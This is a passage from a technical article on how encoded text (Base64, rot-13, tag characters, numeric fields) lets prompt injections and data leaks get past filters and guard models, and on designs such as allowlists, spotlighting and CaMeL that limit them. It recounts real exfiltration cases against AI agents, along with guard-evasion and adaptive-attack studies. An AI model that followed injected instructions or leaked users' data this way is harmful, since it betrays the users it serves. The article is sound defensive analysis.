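The models leaked the secret far more often when asked for YAML than for Base64, although YAML leaves a key unchanged and even the exact-match guard would find it. They apparently treated the YAML request as a formatting job. The Base64 figures may be too low, because the judge had to recognise the secret in encoded text. Most of the models are small or old, so the rates may not apply to current flagship models.

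The stricter wording helped most models, but GPT-4.1 mini still leaked in YAML more often than not. Small changes to the request also affected the results. For example, asking for a TOML comment worked more often than asking for TOML. A developer can avoid depending on such details by keeping keys out of the system message. The application's code can hold a key and add it to a request after the model has chosen what to do.

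### Lists of allowed destinations

A rule that limits where data may go can be enforced without decoding the data. In Rahman and Kim's experiment, an allowlist containing only the trusted host would block every leak by definition, whether the data was encoded in rot-13 or anything else. It would also block legitimate requests to other hosts, so allowlists suit agents that need to reach only a few hosts.

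Such a list works only if an attacker can't receive data at any of the allowed destinations. This has often been false, as cases collected by the software developer Simon Willison show:

| Product | Allowed destination | Why it didn't contain the data |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 | A domain that had expired | Researchers registered it themselves |
| Google Antigravity, November 2025 | A site for inspecting web requests | Anyone can create a log there |
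| Superhuman, January 2026 | Google Docs | It also hosts Google Forms, which can save data from a URL |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Anthropic's own API | The agent could upload files to an attacker's account |

Each list named a domain, but different people can have accounts on one domain, and a domain can change owners. A safer rule would also specify the account and the permitted operation, such as reading a document but not submitting a form.

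OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on domains, since many trusted sites redirect visitors elsewhere. OpenAI instead checks the exact URL. Its agents may load a page automatically only if a separate web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found the same URL in public. The crawler won't have found a URL that a model has just built from a user's email. When a URL fails this check, the agent has to find another source or the user sees a warning.

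This prevents the model from writing data into the address, but its choice of address can still carry information. A choice among *N* addresses carries log₂ *N* bits. With 36 public pages, one for each letter and digit, that is about 5.2 bits, enough for one character per request. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* considers the rule a significant improvement despite this channel. It suggests preventing an agent from requesting the same URL twice in a session, which would make repeated letters, such as those in "noon", harder to send.

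A similar channel worked against Claude in 2026. Claude's tool for fetching web pages accepted URLs only from the user, search results or pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site whose pages offered a separate link for each letter, and Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by following those links. Willison reports that Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages. The site had supplied every URL in the attack, so a check for URLs written by the model would have found nothing.

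### Automatic requests and previews

An application can also block every request that the model's output would trigger. Microsoft (2025) reports that, after one of Rehberger's findings, it used a fixed rule to block leaks through Markdown images, and that it blocks certain untrusted links in a similar way. A user can still leak data by copying an address or clicking a remaining link, but displaying the answer no longer sends data out.

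This protection can fail when an answer moves to another program. The chat services Slack and Discord fetch posted links to show a title and picture, and PromptArmor notes that this sends the same kind of request as a click. Willison (2024) writes in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that an application that posts to Slack can turn off previews for its messages. In a case from May 2026, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. Opening the email loaded outside images, whose addresses could carry links to the user's files.

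If the AI provider's servers make the request, the customer's network may show no trace of it. The researchers who found ShadowLeak, a leak in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, wrote that such attacks were almost impossible for a business customer to detect, according to The Record. The provider therefore has to enforce the rule where its agent makes requests.

### Confirmation by the user

When OpenAI can't verify an address, it may show the user what the agent would send and ask for approval. Similarly, Copilot in Outlook drafts emails but leaves the user to send them.

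Encoding makes user confirmation less effective because people can't judge what they can't understand. Most users can't read a Base64 string in a warning, and tag characters may not appear at all. The warning is more useful if it shows the recipient and states that the address may contain private data, as OpenAI's does. People who see too many warnings learn to click through them, so confirmation works best for rare actions.

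### Tracking where data came from

An application can also label private data when it enters the system and pass the label on to everything derived from that data. A rule then blocks labelled output from going to outside parties. An email rewritten in rot-13 keeps its label. Rahman and Kim recommend this method but didn't test it. FIDES, a Microsoft research system, applies the same general approach, known as information-flow control, to AI agents.

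Each token a model writes can depend on everything in its context, so after the model reads one private email, a cautious system has to label all the model's later output as private, even a search for a café's opening hours. Developers can limit how much output gets this label by dividing the work between separate model calls.

Rahman and Kim tested one such division on Llama 3.1 8B. A planner held the secret and chose the tool call without seeing the web page, while a reader summarised the page without access to the secret. Leaks from the reworded attacks fell from 21 per cent to zero, and the agent still summarised nine of ten harmless pages correctly. The drop to zero follows mostly from the design, because the reader can't leak a secret it doesn't have. The task was also easy to divide, since the planner could choose its action without knowing what the page said. An assistant that has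 to act on the contents of an email would have to pass those contents to the planner, along with any instructions hidden in them.

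## Filters that decode before they judge

A filter on incoming text, like a guard on outgoing text, judges the characters it receives, which a later component may turn into something else. Suppose an application blocks any message that contains "meet at noon". It searches the Base64 string `bWVldCBhdCBub29u`, finds no match and forwards the string to a model, which decodes it into the blocked phrase. The search worked correctly, but its result applies only to the encoded string.

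Filters that use a classifier instead of a list of phrases can fail in the same way. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a fast filter that converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Encoded prompts end up near harmless ones. The filter therefore uses a form of canonicalisation, finding and decoding Base64 before it computes the embedding and adding the label "DECODED" to the result.

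### A filter for tool traffic

In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited a filter of this kind from their own security system, CASCADE. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, puts tool descriptions and results into a model's context, and either may contain an attacker's instructions.

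The filter replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets with Latin ones and digits used as letters with the letters they imitate, so `n00n` becomes "noon". It also reverses seven encodings:

| Encoding | "noon" |
|---|---|
| Base64 | `bm9vbg==` |
| Rot-13 | `abba` |
| Percent-encoding | `%6e%6f%6f%6e` |
| Octal | `\156\157\157\156` |
| HTML entities | `&#110;&#111;&#111;&#110;` |
| Hexadecimal | `6e6f6f6e` |
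| Unicode escapes | `\u006e\u006f\u006f\u006e` |

It then produces four views of the input: the original, the normalised text, a version with repeated characters compressed and a version in lowercase. It needs several views because a change that reveals one disguised word can damage other text. Compressing repeated letters helps with "nooooon", but if it leaves only one letter from each run, it also turns "noon" into "non".

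The filter compares every view with 93 patterns in seven categories, which include direct commands to the model, attempts to obtain its prompt, misuse of tools and data theft. Another 50 terms add to a risk score from 0 to 100. Words typical of normal work, such as "debug" and "explain", suppress weak signals. The filter flags any text that it classifies as an injection or that scores above 50.

In a test on 5,000 texts, the filter flagged 2,124 of the 3,479 malicious ones (61.1 per cent) and 92 of the 1,521 benign ones (6.0 per cent). The median time was 0.63 milliseconds per text. The filter caught 92 per cent of the texts labelled as data theft but only 53 per cent of those labelled "semantic attack", a category that the collection doesn't define. Most real traffic is harmless, so a 6 per cent false-alarm rate would produce many alarms in practice. An agent that made 10,000 harmless tool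 calls a day would trigger about 600.

The catch rate depends heavily on how the collection was built. About two thirds of the texts are other texts placed inside one of five fixed wrappers, four for malicious texts and one for benign ones. A rule that checked only the opening words would catch 72.8 per cent of the malicious texts with no false alarms, outperforming the 93 patterns. On the 1,255 distinct texts without a wrapper, the filter caught 43.5 per cent. Even that figure may be too high, because the researchers developed the system on the same collection.

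One wrapper contained the word "ignore" in percent-encoding, which the filter is designed to decode. The filter flagged 54 per cent of the texts in this wrapper (449 of 826), the same share as in another wrapper that mentioned a "hidden instruction" in plain English. Decoding is therefore probably not the main obstacle. A filter can decode a word correctly and still have no rule that treats it as enough evidence to flag the text.

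CASCADE's full pipeline also compares texts with known examples and can have a language model review doubtful cases. With or without that model, it flagged 94.8 per cent of the malicious texts and 11.7 per cent of the benign ones. Of the 5,000 texts, adding the model reduced the number referred to a person from 3,424 to 1,932 and raised the number blocked from 51 to 1,543. The pipeline used different rules from the separate filter, so the difference in catch rates doesn't show what the added comparison contributed.

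### False alarms after decoding

Decoding can also increase false alarms, because it gives a guard model text it previously couldn't read. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with requests hidden in images and in various text encodings. Text-only guards blocked none of the requests in images, but they blocked 67 to 90 per cent when another model transcribed the images for them.

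The increase in false alarms from transcription depended on the guard model. With transcription, Llama Guard 3 blocked 70 percentage points more of the harmful requests and 9 points more of the harmless ones. WildGuard blocked 84 points more of the harmful requests and 69 points more of the harmless ones. The harmless requests came from a set chosen to provoke false alarms, so the increase is probably smaller on everyday traffic.

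Decoding can also remove evidence. The guards blocked 97.4 per cent of harmful requests in plain text but only 43.4 per cent of the same requests written as program code. They blocked even fewer, 18 to 27 per cent, when a language model restated the code as a plain request. That model paraphrased its input, whereas a conventional Base64 decoder returns the exact bytes. But a conventional decoder can produce nonsense if it decodes text that was never encoded, so a filter should always keep the original as well.

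Zhang and colleagues had the guard judge both versions and blocked a request if it flagged either. This made attacks less successful but increased refusals of harmless requests for all five guards on both models tested. With every guard except the most lenient, the system refused 83 to 91 per cent of harmless requests.

### Whether a guard recovers the content

A guard may pass an encoded harmful request because it failed to decode it, or because it decoded it but still classified it as safe. The share of requests it blocks doesn't distinguish these cases. *Unread or Unenforced* tried to tell them apart by examining the internal values of two open guard models, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and WildGuard (7 billion).

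The researchers gave each guard 100 harmful prompts and 100 benign prompts on matching topics, each in plain text and in 19 encodings. Twelve of the encodings were ciphers and codes such as Base64, hexadecimal, rot-13 and Morse. Two reversed the order of words or characters, and five altered the Unicode characters, for example with look-alike letters or tag characters. The researchers named the encoding in a short line but didn't tell the guard to decode anything.

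The researchers then trained a linear probe on the guard's internal values to separate harmful from benign plain-text prompts. They applied the same probe, without further training, to its values for the encoded prompts. If the probe still separated the two groups, the guard might have recovered something of the original content. A new probe trained on the encoded prompts would have given weaker evidence, because it could have learned any difference between the groups, including one in the encoded characters.

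For each encoding, the researchers tested the probe at 64 places in the guard (two positions in the prompt at each of 32 layers) and kept the best result. An ordinary significance test checks whether such a result could be due to chance by shuffling the labels "harmful" and "benign" many times and measuring how well the probe seems to work on the shuffled data. By this test, the probe worked on 17 of the 19 encodings for Llama Guard and 12 for WildGuard.

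Most of these results were false. The harmful prompts averaged 86 characters and the benign ones 74, and each encoding preserved the difference. A probe that responded only to length could therefore separate the groups without any information about their meaning. To control for this, the researchers shuffled labels only among prompts of similar length, so the shuffled data kept the same link between length and label. The number of encodings on which the probe appeared to work fell to 6 and 7, and further checks reduced it again:

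| Check, added to those above it | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary significance test | 17 | 12 |
| Control for length | 6 | 7 |
| Comparison with undecodable encodings | 4 | 4 |
| Probe tested on prompts it hadn't seen | 3 | 4 |

To find encodings that each guard could not decode, the researchers tested the base model behind it, since a guard can only return a verdict. When asked to write out the plain text, one base model failed completely on 12 of the encodings and the other on 14. The probe's scores on those encodings served as a baseline, because the guard had presumably decoded nothing, and any genuine result had to be clearly better.

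This check removed what would have been the most striking finding. With one Caesar cipher, the probe indicated that Llama Guard had recovered the content of 77% of harmful prompts, but Llama Guard blocked none of them. Its base model couldn't decode any prompt in that cipher, so the probe was almost certainly detecting something else.

In earlier checks, the probe had been trained on the plain text of every prompt, so it could partly recognise individual prompts. In the last check, the researchers trained it on half the prompts and tested it on encoded versions of the other half. In the best case, the chance that it scored a random harmful prompt above a random benign one fell from 98.5 to 84.5 per cent.

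### Harmful prompts that guards passed

The clearest remaining result was for text with zero-width characters inserted among its visible letters. This is closer to the phishing emails that split the word "funding" than to messages written entirely in invisible characters. Llama Guard blocked 83 of the 100 harmful prompts in this form, and WildGuard blocked 71. Of the prompts each filter let through, the probe could recover harmful content from about 8 for Llama Guard and 7 for WildGuard. These figures were 17 and 23 before the researchers tested the probe on unseen prompts.

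These are averages over 200 ways of dividing the prompts in half, and individual results ranged from 2 to 16 for Llama Guard and 2 to 14 for WildGuard. *Unread or Unenforced* treats the averages as lower bounds, because a probe that hasn't seen a prompt is more likely to miss its content. However, the rule for counting a prompt was lenient, since the prompt only had to score higher than three quarters of the benign prompts in the same encoding. If the harmful prompts that got through had scored no higher than benign ones, the rule would still have counted about 4 of the 17 for Llama Guard and 7 of the 29 for WildGuard. The evidence that a guard recovered content and passed it anyway is therefore stronger for Llama Guard.

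Even there, the experiment shows only that the information was present, not that the part of the guard that produces the verdict could have used it. The researchers propose to test this by removing the relevant direction from the guard's internal values and checking whether the verdict changes.

The guards' own verdicts don't depend on the probe, and they varied widely between encodings:

| Encoding | Blocked by Llama Guard 3, of 100 | Blocked by WildGuard, of 100 |
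|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 92 | 75 |
| Full-width letters | 85 | 0 |
| Zero-width characters among letters | 83 | 71 |
| Rot-13 | 2 | 0 |
| Base64 | 0 | 0 |
| Hexadecimal | 0 | 0 |
| Tag characters | 0 | 0 |

Neither guard blocked more than 2 prompts in 100 in any of the twelve ciphers and codes. The base models' failures make it likely that the guards couldn't decode most of them. But the researchers class the ciphers as unmeasured, because the probe's failure on them is not evidence that the guards failed to decode them. A linear probe detects only information that a weighted sum can extract from the place it examines, so it would miss decoded text that a guard might represent in a more complicated way or spread over several tokens.

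High block rates also need a control, because a filter may be reacting to the line that announces an encoding rather than to the encoded prompt. WildGuard blocked 25 of 100 harmful prompts whose letters carried extra accent marks, but it also blocked 44 of 100 harmless plain-text prompts that followed the line announcing that encoding. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) recommends testing harmful and harmless prompts in three forms: plain, encoded, and plain inside the template that announces the encoding. The last form separates the effect of the announcement from that of the encoding. The main result is then the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts, so a model that refuses everything scores zero.

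### Repairs for each kind of failure

If a guard never recovers the content, more training on correct verdicts won't help, because its internal values contain nothing that could improve them. The developer has to decode the text before the guard receives it, or use a guard that can decode it. If the guard recovers the content and passes it anyway, more training on verdicts is the right fix. A developer who knows only the block rate can't tell which fix to use.

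A filter can undo simple alterations and then check the plain text. The two guards blocked 98 and 99 of the 100 harmful prompts in plain text, so removing the zero-width characters should bring both close to those rates. Unicode's standard normalisation, which CASCADE's filter applies, turns full-width letters into ordinary ones, so it should fix WildGuard's complete failure on full-width text. Restoring the plain text would not fix the guards' false alarms, because Llama Guard blocked 23 of the 100 benign prompts in plain text and WildGuard blocked 45.

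### Encodings missing from the list

A filter can decode only the encodings its developer anticipated. Rahman and Kim's outgoing guard stopped every leak in the encodings on its list but none in rot-13, which wasn't on it. Adding rot-13 would fix only that case, and a sender can also invent a code and explain it in the same message. Erziev found that some models can read obscure Unicode encodings without an explanation.

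Encodings can be nested, so seven encodings applied up to three deep give 7 + 49 + 343 = 399 sequences. A filter can decode repeatedly until the text stops changing, but with rot-13 that never happens, because "noon" becomes "abba" and then "noon" again. The filter also has no certain way to find where encoded text begins, because plain words can be valid Base64, and hexadecimal strings usually are too. Adding decoders or rounds of decoding produces more accidental text and so more chances of a false alarm.

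Average results understate how much this choice of encodings helps an attacker. Zhang and colleagues tested eleven ways of disguising a request on two models. Against the best guard, a single disguise succeeded in 17 to 20 per cent of cases on average, but at least one of the eleven worked for 66 per cent of requests on one model and 82 per cent on the other. The best combination of a guard and a decoding step defeated most of the disguises, but at least one still worked for 68 per cent of requests on the first model and 70 per cent on the second.

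*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that a model can be constructed for which no filter much faster than the model itself can separate all harmful inputs from harmless ones. *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), by the security company Adversa AI, reports a practical case in which xAI's assistant Grok could decrypt text by running code, so a filter that only read the encrypted text could not inspect the instructions inside it.

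### Instructions stored as numbers

Unlike a long run of Base64, a list of decimal numbers in a field meant for them doesn't look encoded, so there is little reason for a text filter to examine it. In *Hiding in Plain Floats*, Sinha and Chavan (2026) built a test application that accepted files of numeric settings for generating sounds or landscapes. The application's own code converted some of the numbers into part of a report, and a language model then summarised the report or extracted fields from it. The attacker controlled the numbers but not the code or the model's instructions.

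The hidden text was false information about the file, such as a failing quality grade, marked with a made-up code. An attack succeeded if the code appeared in the model's answer. The strongest defence in the main test combined two text classifiers, one of them trained on the attackers' exact wording, and scanned both the uploaded file and the finished report. The researchers varied where the text was readable and ran 14,400 trials on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6:

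| Where the text was readable | Success, no defence | Success, both scans |
|---|---|---|
| File and report | 92.7% | 0% |
| File only | 98.3% | 0% |
| Report only | 84.8% | 0% |
| Neither | 94.0% | 94.3% |

The scans caught the text whenever either one received it as readable prose. In the last row, neither did, because the file contained only numbers and the report displayed the recovered text in fragments. The trained classifier missed every sample; its confidence never exceeded 0.225, and its alarm threshold was 0.5. A larger classifier trained on the same material also missed them all. Both were trained on attacks written in prose, so a detector trained on attacks stored as numbers might still catch them.

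The 94.3 per cent figure overstates how often the models were fully deceived, because it includes answers that quoted the code but refused to accept it. By a stricter measure, the false quality grade succeeded in 81.6 per cent of trials, and an attempt to control how the answer began succeeded in 28.8 per cent. Sinha and Chavan built the application for the experiment and don't claim that real products convert numbers this way.

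A simple check for the format in which the report displayed the recovered data reduced the attack's success rate from 95.6 per cent to zero. Checking whether the numbers described a valid object of the stated type also caught the attack. Both checks are specific to this case. For other applications, Sinha and Chavan recommend validating numeric fields before any code converts them, and omitting from the report any converted section that the task doesn't need. Omitting those sections works even if nobody recognises the encoding, because the hidden text never reaches the model.

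### What filters do well

An incomplete list of encodings is still useful because attackers reuse familiar ones, which a filter can decode quickly. CASCADE's filter took less than a millisecond on a typical text, while the language model that reviewed the full system's doubtful cases took about 2.5 seconds. In *DecipherGuard* (2025), a guard that deciphers prompts before classifying them stopped 94 per cent of 18,790 malicious prompts, while four existing guards stopped 29 to 57 per cent. These figures cover only malicious prompts, so they don't show how many harmless ones the guard would also stop.

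A filter can flag rare characters, such as tag characters outside flag emoji, even if it can't decode them. The two guard models blocked none of the harmful prompts written in tag characters, but a rule that checks the range of code points would have flagged all of them.

Filtering out the common encodings also limits attackers to rarer ones, which models may read less reliably. GPT-4 decoded rot-13 better than the rarer Caesar shifts, and small models failed on most of the encodings in *Unread or Unenforced*. This benefit of filtering shrinks as models improve and largely disappears when an assistant can run code to decode the text.

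## How to find the gap and where to enforce the boundary

Each decoder added to a filter narrows the gap between the application's parser and the model's reading, but the list of possible encodings has no end. A developer can do better by asking what makes the gap dangerous. Let *s* be a string and *c* its context, meaning the rest of the prompt. Write *P*(*s*) for the result that the application's parser gets from the string and *M*(*s*, *c*) for the model's reading. If *s* is `6d656574206174206e6f6f6e`, then *P*(*s*) is a valid record identifier, while *M*(*s*, *c*) may be "meet at noon". An outsider can exploit the difference when four conditions hold at once:

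1. The outsider controls *s*, or enough of it to matter.
2. *M*(*s*, *c*) contains something that *P*(*s*) doesn't.
3. The application's checks cover only *s* or *P*(*s*).
4. The model can do something that the outsider may not.

Removing any one of them stops the attack, and each has its own repair:

| Condition | Repair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider controls the string | The application issues the value, or signs it and rejects altered copies | A signed page cursor |
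| Model recovers extra content | Keep the string out of the prompt, or narrow its format until little fits | Dropping the fragment from a URL |
| Checks miss that content | Convert the text to the form the model will receive, then check it | Removing tag characters before a scan |
| Model has more authority than the outsider | Withhold the tool or data, or have code check the outsider's own rights | A list of allowed destinations |

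Code can completely remove the first, second and fourth conditions. It can't do the same for the third, because a complete check would have to cover *M*(*s*, *c*), which nobody can work out in advance for every string and context. Splitting forged role markers into ordinary tokens, which Zhan and colleagues treat as the defender's choice, only partly addresses the second condition, since the model may still infer a new speaker from the words.

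### Proving that two parsers agree

If a developer could prove that the parser and the model always derive the same content, the second condition would not hold. Sassaman and Patterson, who had worked on the certificate attacks, later studied such proofs with Sergey Bratus and colleagues. They used formal language theory, which classifies input formats by how powerful a machine must be to recognise them.

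For the simplest formats, a program can determine whether two checkers accept exactly the same strings. A checker for twelve-digit numbers only has to track how many digits it has read, so it needs 14 states, one for each count from 0 to 12 and one for rejection. To compare two such checkers, the program follows both through the same inputs and records each pair of states they reach, of which there are at most 14 × 14 = 196. If one checker accepts and the other rejects in any of these pairs, they disagree on the input that led there. Otherwise, they agree on every string of any length.

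Formats with nesting, such as lists that contain other lists, need a more powerful description, called a context-free grammar. For these grammars, the general question is undecidable, meaning no program can take any two of them and always answer correctly. In 1997, Géraud Sénizergues proved that a method does exist for deterministic grammars, whose parsers read from left to right with at most one rule to apply at each step. The question is also undecidable for formats that need a general-purpose program to interpret them. Sassaman and colleagues therefore advise designers to keep input formats simple enough to prove that their parsers agree. Someone may still prove that two particular complex parsers agree, but designers can't count on it.

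The two parsers also have to produce the same result from each string, not just accept the same strings. In the certificate attack, the authority and the browser both accepted the certificate but read different names from it.

A language model with fixed weights and a limited context is finite, so somebody could in principle list everything it does, and undecidability isn't the main obstacle to comparing it with a parser. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, and tests can only sample them. The model also has no published grammar to compare the parser with. The parser and the model would have to agree in every context, including contexts that contain other text by the same attacker, and the vendor's next update would invalidate the result. Developers can prove properties of the parser and the code around the model, so any guarantee has to come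 from those.

### Searching an application for the gap

Finding the gap is easiest when the developer starts from the finished prompt, because starting from the input forms misses log lines, file names and tool results. The developer records the exact text the model receives, and the token IDs if the model runs on the company's own server, then traces each piece to whoever can write it. Every piece that an outsider can influence is a possible gap.

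Next, the developer plants a harmless sentence in each candidate field, in every encoding that the field's parser accepts. As in the test for unrequested Base64 decoding, the developer then asks the model a question that only this sentence answers. In a second round, the developer replaces the sentence with a harmless request, such as to include a certain word in a summary, to see whether the model acts on what it decodes. Finally, the developer lists the tools and data that the model can reach while this text is in its context. If the model followed the request, an outsider may be able to use any of them.

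These tests should report the best result as well as the average, because a low average can be misleading. Rahman and Kim rewrote one of their successful pages in five ways. On average, these wordings succeeded 52 per cent of the time on GPT-4o, but the chance that at least one of three randomly chosen wordings worked was about 96 per cent.

The search for gaps continues after release. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and its tool calls. Attackers will probably have to refine their text by trial and error, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal an attack early.

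### A reference field on a support form

Suppose a shop's support form asks for an order reference, and an assistant that reads the tickets can look up orders and issue refunds. One version of the form accepts 64 characters of Base64. At six bits per character, the field holds 384 bits, or 48 bytes. This value fits exactly:

`TGV0IHVzIG1lZXQgYXQgbm9vbiBieSB0aGUgb2xkIGNsb2NrIGluIHRoZSBwYXJr`

It decodes to "Let us meet at noon by the old clock in the park". An instruction of the same length would fit too.

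Another version of the field accepts twelve digits. A decimal digit carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so the field holds about 39.9 bits, or just under 5 bytes. A sender who writes A as 01, B as 02 and so on can fit six letters ("noon" is `14151514`), but something would have to lead the model to read the number as letters.

If the shop needs the longer references, it can treat them in at least three ways:

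| Treatment | What the model receives | What an outsider can send through the field |
|---|---|---|
| Format check | All 64 characters | Any 48 bytes |
| Decode and scan | All 64 characters, unless the scan objects | Any 48 bytes that the scan doesn't recognise |
| Database key | A number from the shop's own database | No text |

The format check confirms only that the value is Base64. Decoding the value and scanning it would stop a known phrase, but 48 bytes are enough for an unfamiliar wording or a second layer of encoding.

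With the third treatment, ordinary code looks up the reference, confirms that the order belongs to the customer who sent the ticket, and gives the model only the key, such as `order 4821`. The shop's database assigned that number, so the outsider can't write anything into it. If the lookup fails, the model receives a fixed message that no order matched. This treatment removes the first two conditions for the field, whatever the model can decode. The model can no longer help a customer who mistyped a reference, but a conventional program can, by comparing the value with the customer's recent orders.

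The twelve-digit format is a good second choice if the parser enforces it strictly. In Python, for instance, the usual pattern for a digit, `\d`, also matches digits from other scripts. Unicode has more than 600 of these, so twelve of them can carry about 14 bytes instead of 5. The parser should accept only the characters 0 to 9.

The capacity figure is useful for comparing formats, but it doesn't account for several ways to get harmful content through. An outsider can split content across fields or tickets, and ten twelve-digit fields hold about 50 bytes, slightly more than the single Base64 field. A short value can also rely on text elsewhere for its meaning, such as a message that explains the letter code. The damage a value can do isn't proportional to its length. A valid twelve-digit number may be another customer's order reference, which is dangerous even without hidden content if the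 assistant opens any order it is given. The form almost certainly also has a free-text message box, where an outsider can write instructions in plain English. Narrowing the reference field doesn't restrict that box, which the assistant has to read to do its job.

### Marking untrusted text by encoding it

When text has to reach the model, some developers use the model's decoding ability as a defence. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) proposes three ways of altering untrusted text so that the model can recognise it as data. Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the text. Datamarking puts a symbol between its words, as in `meet^at^noon`. Encoding converts the text to Base64 or a similar code. In each case, the system message describes the alteration and tells the model not to follow instructions in the altered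 text.

The Microsoft researchers tested these methods on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack succeeded in about 60 per cent of summaries with no defence, and delimiting cut that roughly in half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1 per cent, and encoding to 0.0 per cent. On questions about a document, the rates were 8.0 per cent with datamarking and 1.8 per cent with encoding. A summary that also mentioned the keyword didn't count as a successful attack.

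A poor decoder can't do its own task on encoded text. GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance on standard language tests fell sharply with encoding, while GPT-4's held up on most of them, so Hines and colleagues recommended encoding only for the most capable models. Zhang, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings*, later ran a wider range of tasks. These are their results for GPT-4o in its version of May 2024:

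| Treatment of outside text | Attack success, four data sets | Academic knowledge | Mathematics in several languages | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6–36.8% | 79.9 | 53.1 | 49.6 |
| Base64 | 0–5.7% | 64.9 | 5.2 | 14.1 |
| Mixture of encodings | 0–1.5% | 75.5 | 52.0 | 44.9 |

Base64 stopped most of the attacks, but the model lost nearly all its ability to do mathematics. This is consistent with the favourable GPT-4 results of 2024. In the later tests, GPT-4 also kept its scores on reading comprehension and on judging the tone of film reviews, but its scores fell heavily on mathematics and open questions. The loss may be smaller now because current models decode short Base64 phrases very accurately, though a short phrase is much easier than a page of mathematics.

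The mixture in the last row gives the model the outside text three times, in plain form, in Base64 and in a Caesar cipher, and combines the answers. A free-form answer takes four calls to the model. Because one version is plain text, the defence depends on the final step discarding an answer that an attacker has influenced.

The choice of code matters too. Rot-13 is its own inverse, so an attacker who knows that the application uses it can write `abba` and have the application turn it into `noon`. Hines and colleagues prefer Base64, which they call a one-way transformation that the attacker can't control. This slightly overstates its protection, because Base64 is easy to reverse, and someone who can submit arbitrary bytes can choose the letters that come out. But the output has no spaces, and producing most English words would require input bytes that aren't valid text, so an application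 that accepts only valid text is fairly safe from this attack.

A model has to decode the encoded text to be useful for the task, so it can also read any instruction in that text. The defence therefore depends on the model declining to follow the instruction. Hines and colleagues acknowledge that they don't clearly understand why spotlighting helps. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) offers a partial explanation for a version that inserts a marker into the text at fixed intervals. That version worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the phrases that trigger an attack, and it roughly doubled the number of tokens in the untrusted text. If that is the mechanism, the model hasn't learned who wrote the text, and an attacker can look for phrases that still work when a marker interrupts them.

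### Attackers who adapt

The tests of encoding used fixed attacks written without the defence in mind. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) let attackers adapt to each of twelve published defences. In its automated search, one language model proposed new wordings to try on the defended system, and another scored the results from 1 to 10. The better attempts then served as examples for the next round. On AgentDojo, this search succeeded against spotlighting more than 95 per cent of the time, whereas fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time.

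The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, which produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting. On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent and the participants collectively succeeded in all. The search also defeated three of the four detection filters, including Google's Model Armor, more than 90 per cent of the time, and the fourth 71 per cent of the time.

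These attackers had feedback from the system and plenty of computing power, unlike someone who sends a single email. The spotlighting they attacked was the delimiter form, which Hines and colleagues had already advised against because an attacker who learns the symbols can copy them. No published test of this strength exists for the encoding form, but there is some reason to think it is vulnerable too. Against a defence that repeats the user's request, one successful text presented the attacker's task as a required step in the user's. That argument doesn't depend on copying a delimiter, and a model that decodes the text will decode the argument as well.

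Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can't prove a defence is robust, even if every attack tried against it fails. Spotlighting is worth using because it takes little work to add and reduces casual attacks, but a developer shouldn't give an assistant more authority because of it.

### Planning before reading

Removing the fourth condition makes it unnecessary to know how the model reads the text. David C reports a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from somebody, it should have only that person's privileges. With the customer's privileges, an assistant reading a message from the support form could show that customer's orders and request a refund, but not approve one. In a similar example from CERT.at, a model that has read an email may propose a calendar entry but not delete an appointment.

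The rule is hard to apply when a task needs both untrusted text and real authority. An employee may want the assistant to read a customer's message and change the delivery date in it, which the customer can't do alone. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, handles such tasks by fixing the actions before any model reads the message. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes how it works. A planning model sees only the trusted user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

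```
message = read_message(4821)
day = extract(message, "delivery date requested")
set_delivery_date(4821, day)
```

An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program line by line. For the second line, it calls another model, the quarantined model, which has no tools and only reads the message and returns the date. The interpreter stores the date as a variable with a label, called a capability, that records where the value came from. Before the third line runs, a policy written in ordinary code checks whether a value with this label may be used in that line's call.

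If the message also contains an encoded request for a refund, the quarantined model may well decode it, but it cannot issue one. The planning model never receives the request, and the program has no refund step. This is true whether the request is encoded in Base64, tag characters or a newly invented code. An outsider can still influence the value of `day`.

### Attack rates and finished tasks

Recent tests confirm that these designs stop most injected actions, but they often greatly reduce the number of tasks completed. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and DRIFT, a related defence that plans first and then validates each step, on models including DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. In nine combinations of model and defence, attack success never exceeded 6.4 per cent. When there was no attack, these combinations completed between 26.3 and 66.7 per cent of tasks. Gemini 2.5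 Flash with no defence completed 63.2 per cent, and attacks on it succeeded up to 50.4 per cent of the time.

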